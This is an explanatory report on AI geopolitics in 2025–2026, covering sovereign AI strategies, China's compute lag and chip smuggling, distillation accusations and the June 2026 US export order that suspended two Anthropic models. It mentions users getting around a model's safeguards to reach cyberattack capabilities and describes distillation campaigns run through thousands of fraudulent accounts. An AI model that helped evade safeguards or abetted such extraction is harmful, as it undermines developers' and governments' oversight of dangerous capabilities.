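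It is less clear that superintelligence would let one country disarm another. A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, though the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could still keep them hidden. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. The Lowy Institute compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb and expects the first country to have it to lose its monopoly, as the United States soon did, unless its advantage is immediately decisive.

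Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead is also valuable because the leading country could spend part of it on making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and Washington would slow down. Hegseth's remark about alignment does not suggest that Washington would. A lead of several months is therefore worth having for cyber defence, but keeping it is not worth unlimited risk unless self-improvement turns out to be fast and the leader can control the result.

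### What countries mean by sovereign AI

How the great powers see the AI race affects what other countries can buy. According to AI Frontiers, other countries need a patron if Washington treats AI as a weapon, but only money if it treats AI like oil. A country that wants to depend less on Washington's choice can pursue sovereign AI, a term with at least four meanings.

| Meaning | What the state needs | What others can still withhold | Spending it justifies |
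|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the supply chain | Chip factories, data centres, power and models at home | Nothing, if the state achieves it | Factories, power stations and frontier training |
| Holding the weights | A model file it can run, whether home-made or downloaded | Chips and, for downloaded models, new versions | Training national models or adapting open ones |
| Legal jurisdiction over data | Computers and operators subject only to its own law | The models and the chips | Certified domestic cloud services |
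| Withstanding a cut-off | A substitute that keeps essential services running | The best models, at some cost to the user | Reserve compute and second suppliers |

France puts unusual weight on which country's laws apply to its data. Its SecNumCloud certificate for cloud services requires protection from non-European law, because US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand data that American-owned companies store abroad, even in France. French leaders object less to foreign funding for data centers. Much of the €109 billion in AI investment that President Macron announced in February 2025 was to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates.

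Canada applies the word "sovereign" mainly to computing capacity. The government's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 committed C$2 billion, up to half of it for public supercomputers and the rest to attract private data centres and help companies pay for compute. The five American technology companies with the largest AI budgets together expect to invest more than that per day in 2026.

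South Korea comes closest to the second meaning, and wants weights that Koreans have trained themselves. In 2025 the government chose five groups to build national models, with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's group because the group had reused part of an Alibaba model. The government would have had no reason to object to this if it had only wanted a working model that nobody could switch off.

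Britain's government promised in January 2025 to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Liu counts the British and South Korean strategies among those that generally favour building every layer at home, but British spending does not fit this description well. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which has up to £500 million, works like a venture capital firm, and its investments include Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent. Such a stake may give Britain a strong position in one industry, but it would not keep a British hospital's AI running if an American supplier withdrew.

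India's strategy combines several meanings of sovereignty. Its IndiaAI Mission of March 2024 set aside about $1.25 billion over five years for shared chips, Indian models and data. India also has India Stack, a set of public systems for identity, payments and data sharing on which private companies build services. India Stack gives the state influence through rules and shared infrastructure, even where it does not make the underlying technology.

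Some proposals for these countries keep the idea of a race but set a different goal. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that Britain and Canada cannot keep pace with the superpowers in building larger models, but can win by using good models in farming, shipbuilding and health care. Businesses have adopted the language of a race too. In December 2026 eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, joined together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit* (2026).

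### Whether self-reliance is possible

Total self-reliance in AI, the first meaning in the table, may be out of reach for every country. Liu, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, calls it an illusion. China is the largest supplier of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea have purified about 69 per cent of the silicon it uses. The United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Liu proposes that middle powers form small coalitions in which each member supplies something the others need. For example, companies in France, Israel, the United States and Sweden make different parts of the optical components for advanced AI chips.

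Liu also warns that attempts at independence can backfire, citing Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, and a regional supply chain broke apart. But the case also supports pursuing independence, because South Korea managed to replace particular products that Japan had withheld, even though it could never have made everything itself.

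García-Herrero and Dutta defend this kind of partial control. They accept that no country outside the United States and China can build the whole chain on its own. But they think rules alone are too weak, because a foreign supplier can withdraw its technology whatever the local law requires. They propose that several countries share enough compute to move critical work onto it, test models and keep operating during a disruption. The members would still depend on American or Chinese technology, but if a supplier withdrew it, they could keep going long enough to negotiate. The shared compute would only have to run existing models, not train a new one, to cover a suspension like the 19-day one in June 2026.

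The plan has gaps. The coalition would need models to run on its shared computers, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so preparing for an American cut-off could make it more dependent on China. The members would also have to agree in advance whose hospitals and ministries would get priority. García-Herrero and Dutta concede that existing arrangements, such as Europe's shared supercomputers under EuroHPC, provide only parts of what they propose.

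The size of the reserve needed depends on how hard it is to switch AI systems. García-Herrero and Dutta think leaving an established system is much harder than changing the currency of a trade contract, because courts, hospitals and tax offices build their procedures and software around it. Arbel and Tokson cite the opposite view, that users treat models as interchangeable and move between them for price or convenience. Both views can be right, for different users. A software company can often send its questions to a different model within a day, but a tax office that rents its model, data storage and computers from one foreign company has to replace all of them at once.

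## How Chinese developers stay close with fewer advanced chips

China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States, but its best models are only months behind. This is less surprising than it sounds, because frontier AI advances so fast that even a large shortage of compute causes a fairly short delay. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that frontier developers were using four to five times more training compute each year, and that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying 4.5 by 3 gives growth of about 13.5 times a year in effective compute, which is a doubling every 3.2 months. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would then trail by:

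3.2 months × log₂(5) ≈ 7.4 months

That is close to the lag evaluators have measured. The calculation is rough, because the growth rates are two years old and national totals do not separate training from answering users' questions, but it can be used to compare explanations for China's position. If China lost half its compute, its lag would grow by about three months. Using methods a year out of date would triple the compute its developers need and add about five months.

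### What American law allows

Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed American companies' applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation, case by case. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which also covers equivalent and weaker chips. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 remain off limits.

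The licences require an independent American laboratory to test every shipment and exporters to list any customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The law firm Baker McKenzie links the policy to a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which gives the government the share of revenue President Trump had demanded.

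Few of these chips have arrived. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export control office pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was also an obstacle, because it has been trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. Licensed H200s therefore explain almost none of China's position.

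Until November, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips more easily than buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. But a company based in Singapore could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. On 16 November the bureau issued a rule to stop this. Chip exporters and data centres must now check whether customers have Chinese owners, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences.

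### Smuggled and rented chips

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By the formula above, they shorten Chinese developers' lag by about three months. Huawei is probably the only single source of chips that matters more.

The best-known case involves both chip rental and alleged smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed and could not find about 50,000 of the chips, but later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

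In another case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has a few hundred, so it is hard to believe the servers all stayed there. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

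Renting leaves more of a record than smuggling, so estimates of it are a little firmer. The South China Morning Post, as cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put the foreign compute available to Chinese companies in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. That is roughly what Huawei will make all year. The forecast of 2.8 million for the end of 2027 dates from October, before the new rule.

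### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its main weakness is manufacturing. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. Together, the gaps in output and performance mean Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

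Huawei's chips are less advanced than Nvidia's mainly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan can. Chinese versions of the machines will probably not be ready before 2030.

Huawei is trying to work around this in several ways. It makes larger chips, though these cost more and have more defects. It designs them to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which are precise enough for many AI tasks. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's fastest links connect 72. However, chips that are far apart in Huawei's system will exchange data more slowly. From 2030, Huawei intends to stack layers of circuits. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028, with better layers.

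Memory is another limit. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless it has high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside it. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes this memory in volume. Huawei sells AI chips with memory it calls its own, but it has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much more of it Huawei can get.

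*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand. It is also looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, but exports would leave fewer of these scarce chips for Chinese developers.

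### Training with less compute

Chinese developers have published much of what they know about saving compute. The best-known example is DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. The network consists of many small sections, called experts, and a selection step sends each fragment to a few of them. The computation needed for training depends mostly on the weights in use, so V3 needed about an eighteenth as much as a conventional network of the same size, although the conventional network would also have learned more. DeepSeek made further savings by using 8-bit numbers for many calculations and by compressing the data the model stores about earlier text.

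DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. Meta had reported 11 times as many, 30.8 million, for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality released five months earlier.

Other Chinese companies have reported comparable gains. In 2025 Alibaba described Qwen3-Next, a model that used about 3 billion of its 80 billion weights at a time. Alibaba said it took less than a tenth of the compute to train as an older, conventional Qwen model and performed better. Moonshot worked on the rule for how much to adjust each weight after an error. It reported that its version of one such rule, Muon, needed about half the usual compute, and then used Muon in Kimi K2.

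DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the rental of chips for the final training run, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. It leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that settled the design, as DeepSeek's report stated. It also leaves out the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. A country that bases its budget for a frontier model on the cost of the final run will set aside too little money.

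Efficiency also explains less of China's position than the headlines about DeepSeek suggested, because American developers can read the same reports and apply the same methods on far more chips. By the formula, good methods keep Chinese developers from falling about five months further behind for every year of progress in technique. To close the gap through better methods, Chinese developers would have to find efficiency gains that American developers did not have.

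### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have saved work by training on American models' answers. A developer collects a large number of questions, has a stronger model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model learns the steps too. This replaces some of the slow trial and error of later training and some of the examples a developer would otherwise pay specialists to write, but it does not replace the first and most expensive stage of training.

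American accusations of distillation grew through 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. In April, a White House memo alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen, as Chen and Zhang (2026) recount in the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

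The most detailed charges came in a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

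The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The entry may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, or be a mistake. Either way, the use of GPT-5 cannot explain the releases that made DeepSeek famous.

The published numbers also leave in doubt the claim that distillation is "the core". If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 fragments of text, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion fragments in V3's first stage of training. A small amount of excellent data can matter a lot in the later stages, especially for programming and reasoning, and the agencies allege far more traffic than Anthropic did in February. Still, distilled answers alone would not be enough to build a model.

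Beijing has denied wrongdoing more than it has denied that Chinese firms distill American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry instead credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is mainly about fake accounts, violations of terms of use and scale. The commerce ministry's reply does not address the fake accounts.

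American officials do not believe distillation can produce an equal model. The April memo said that copies do not reach the original's full capability, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese developers who distil "can never get ahead of us". Distillation most likely shortens the lag by some months in the skills it targets, but developers still have to do the rest of the work. It will be difficult to stop, because any defence has to distinguish a copier from a large paying customer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

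### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Publishing weights helps developers that are short of chips, because hosting companies in other countries run the model on their own hardware and the developer can win users without finding the compute to serve them. Foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese company can run the model themselves. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave two other reasons for publishing: secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and openness attracts talented staff.

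Openness also makes Chinese developers as a group more efficient. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek V3, which spared it many experiments. Because dozens of developers share a limited supply of chips, avoiding repeated experiments matters more in China than in the United States, where each of the largest companies can run its own.

Chinese models are widely used abroad, but governments have been slower to switch to them. Chinese models dominate open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, and Kimi K3 has gained users in the United States. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found national projects built on Chinese models in six countries, up from almost none before 2025, but three-fifths of the foreign models that governments build on are still American.

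Some leading Chinese models are closed, or are opened only after a delay. Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen models closed since Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after releasing the model. Such a delay lets a developer be the only seller of its new model for a while. There is no sign yet of a general retreat from open weights, but the commercial case for publishing them weakens as a company gets enough chips and customers to sell access itself.

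### Electricity and state support

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so its developers can run less efficient chips in larger numbers. The state also lowers their costs. In 2025, several provinces cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported. The third national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

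Power does not make up for missing chips, however. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The campus has buildings for up to 286 megawatts of AI computing and is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. Its working chips provide about as much compute as 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2 in the United States, the world's largest AI site. Electricity and subsidies therefore explain little of how close Chinese models are to the frontier today. They will matter more if Chinese factories can supply enough chips to fill the buildings.

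### Whether the controls work

Supporters of chip controls say the controls limit the scale of Chinese AI, and critics say they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. The evidence supports both claims.

Huawei's output and the Inner Mongolia campus are good evidence of limited scale, as is the total number of AI chips shipped in China, which the research firm IDC expects to grow by only 19 per cent in 2026. But IDC's figures, reported by Reuters and collected in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), also show Chinese suppliers quickly replacing Nvidia. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by 86 per cent to 572,000. Huawei's chairman has since said its chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the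 country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly the whole market.

Even a large share of a market that is short of chips is a small amount of compute. China's wish for its own chips was official policy years before 2022, so American controls did not create it, but they did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the effects of two possible US policies. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly limits rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The last column below applies the formula from the start of this section to Rhodium's figures.

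| US policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | Slow | 5 | 7 months |
| Rental through American companies | Fast | 3 | 5 months |
| Strict enforcement | Slow | 17 | 13 months |
| Strict enforcement | Fast | 5 | 7 months |

If the critics are entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and looser ones keep it slow, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the United States a bigger lead in the meantime, twelvefold in 2027 instead of sevenfold, but by 2030 China would have a chip industry that Washington could no longer cut off.

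The choice therefore depends on when a lead matters most. Anthropic and others who expect AI to start building its own successors soon want the largest possible lead in the next few years. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, regards such self-improvement as ordinary progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Each position suits its holder's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells to them.

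### What would change the lag

The lag would grow most if Washington closed several routes at once. Ahmed bases the warning of a nine-month gap on the combination of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the campaign against distillation. Winter-Levy (2026) describes a similar scenario in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. The gap could grow rapidly if progress depends heavily on compute, developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps enforcing its controls.

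China could narrow the gap by solving its memory shortage, making more chips, or finding compute-saving methods that American developers do not already use. A looser American policy on rentals would help sooner than any of these. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely not commit to either loosening or tightening its policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting.

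Slower progress at the frontier would lengthen China's lag in months without making Chinese models any weaker relative to American ones than they are now. If effective compute doubled every six months instead of every 3.2, a fivefold shortage would mean a lag of 14 months.

The November rule won't affect test scores immediately. It restricts shipments and transfers of chips, so it will probably affect new data centres before existing ones. Chinese developers will mostly train the models they release in early 2027 on chips they had before the rule took effect.

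## How the United States cut off foreign access to its best models in June 2026

For years, American export controls on AI applied mainly to chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to finished models for the first time. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries. The government withdrew it within three weeks but did not give up the power to issue another.

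### Before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the company considered a public release too risky. The organisations used it to search their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They were spread across more than 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity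 agency, ENISA, was due to join as well.

That same day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

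On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed some requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order and its withdrawal

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and access its cyberattack capabilities.

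Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and the order covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in California. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who they are. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

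The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) cites reports that the request was a 90-minute ultimatum. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything in the report that had alarmed the government, and later named Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 as one of them. If so, the order withheld from foreigners something they could already get from China. Anthropic's claim rests on its own tests, but the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to regard the report as misleading.

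Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners could use it too, but the organisations that regained access were all American. On 30 June he rescinded the controls on both models after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners did not get Mythos 5 back at the same time. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to them.

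Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance security-related capabilities, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for government tests. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* calls such promises conditions of the model's return, while Anthropic presents them partly as an extension of its existing work.

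### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was unavailable. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July.

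| Period | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| From 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations, with talks on foreign partners | Approved companies, then public from 9 July |

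Sources differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step at the government's request and the best route to a wide release, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* calls the limit an agreement, whereas Wingrove and Metz write that OpenAI acted under pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it and said the company had planned an open launch.

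There is no public sign that OpenAI received an export order, so it could probably have refused. But two weeks earlier, the government had shut down a competitor's best models after that competitor reportedly turned down a request. OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but that shutdown made refusing risky.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legality depends on whether a person in Paris who gets an answer from Claude has received an export from the United States.

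The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, and the government does not publish it. The department had regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described such letters as an established tool but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

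Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it Commerce relied on two authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might otherwise reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

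The government's argument is strongest for a model's weights, because they are the technology itself and an Anthropic employee who works with them directly has plainly received it. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But weights were not on the control list in June 2026. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and Trump's Commerce Department announced four months later that it was rescinding that rule.

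Ordinary users get only text, never the weights or code. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export controls. Many members evidently thought existing law did not cover it.

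Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the paper argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

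Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that particular answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. That could justify blocking those answers, but the argument is much harder to apply to an ordinary request, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet. The letter also names the models without mentioning their outputs.

The geographical scope is also a weakness. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Commerce used it to restrict every foreigner, including the British and the Japanese. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible, but he wrote the day before the letter became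 public. The published text gives the government a fair case for controlling model weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company builds software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it told the court that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law. It also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The suit was pending when Lutnick withdrew the order, and no ruling has become public since. A judge may well find nothing left to decide now that the order is gone, which would leave unresolved whether the government can issue a similar order for another model.

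### What foreign users lost

The practical loss was small for most foreign customers, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, kept working throughout. A company that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have suffered far more. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, an opinion article by Kohli (2026) for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, overstated the loss by saying that businesses around the world had built their work on a model that vanished overnight.

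The order created work for companies with international staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every internal tool that might call either model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically, and to identify which foreign employees had access to them. American firms had to do this too, because a foreign programmer in Texas counted as a foreign user.

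Organisations defending important systems had more to lose. Mythos 5 is mainly meant for finding and repairing flaws before attackers find them, and foreign defenders regained access later than American ones. The letter named only the two new models, so it did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which limited the defenders' loss. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, points out that nationality is a strange way to sort users by risk. For example, the order shut out a French engineer protecting a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal.

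Politicians, especially in France, reacted far more strongly than the practical damage would explain. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella on the right urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Many of them were possible presidential candidates, so their remarks are better evidence of the mood in French politics than of government policy. The European Commission's response was calmer, with spokesperson Thomas Regnier saying that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

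Comparable public statements from the Canadian, British and Asian governments are hard to find. Some of the sharpest complaints on their citizens' behalf came from Americans. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he had "no words" for a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A former US official told the New York Times that it was "absurd" to treat Canadians this way. Allied leaders had a chance to raise the matter directly the following week, when the G7 discussed access to frontier AI at Evian.

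The order may also have reduced foreign trust in American companies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that such controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Three weeks is too short to measure such an effect, and few customers had an equally good model to switch to.

### A security measure or a licensing system

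Christakis thinks the order was a security measure that hit foreigners by accident of law. The administration's first request was reportedly that Anthropic withdraw the model from everyone, Americans included. When the company refused, officials needed a power they could use that day, and none of the obvious alternatives would have worked as quickly:

- **Export controls** can take effect by letter, but they govern what foreigners receive and give no obvious basis for stopping an American from using an American product at home.
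- **Emergency economic powers** require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.
- **The Defense Production Act** is mainly a means of making companies produce things and give defence orders priority.
- **A product recall**, of the kind the government can use for medicines, does not exist for AI software.

The 26 June exemption supports this reading because it restored access for the partners' foreign employees, which officials would have been unlikely to do if they mainly wanted to keep the model from foreigners. This reading doesn't explain why American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before those in allied countries.

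Some also suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence that hostility was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

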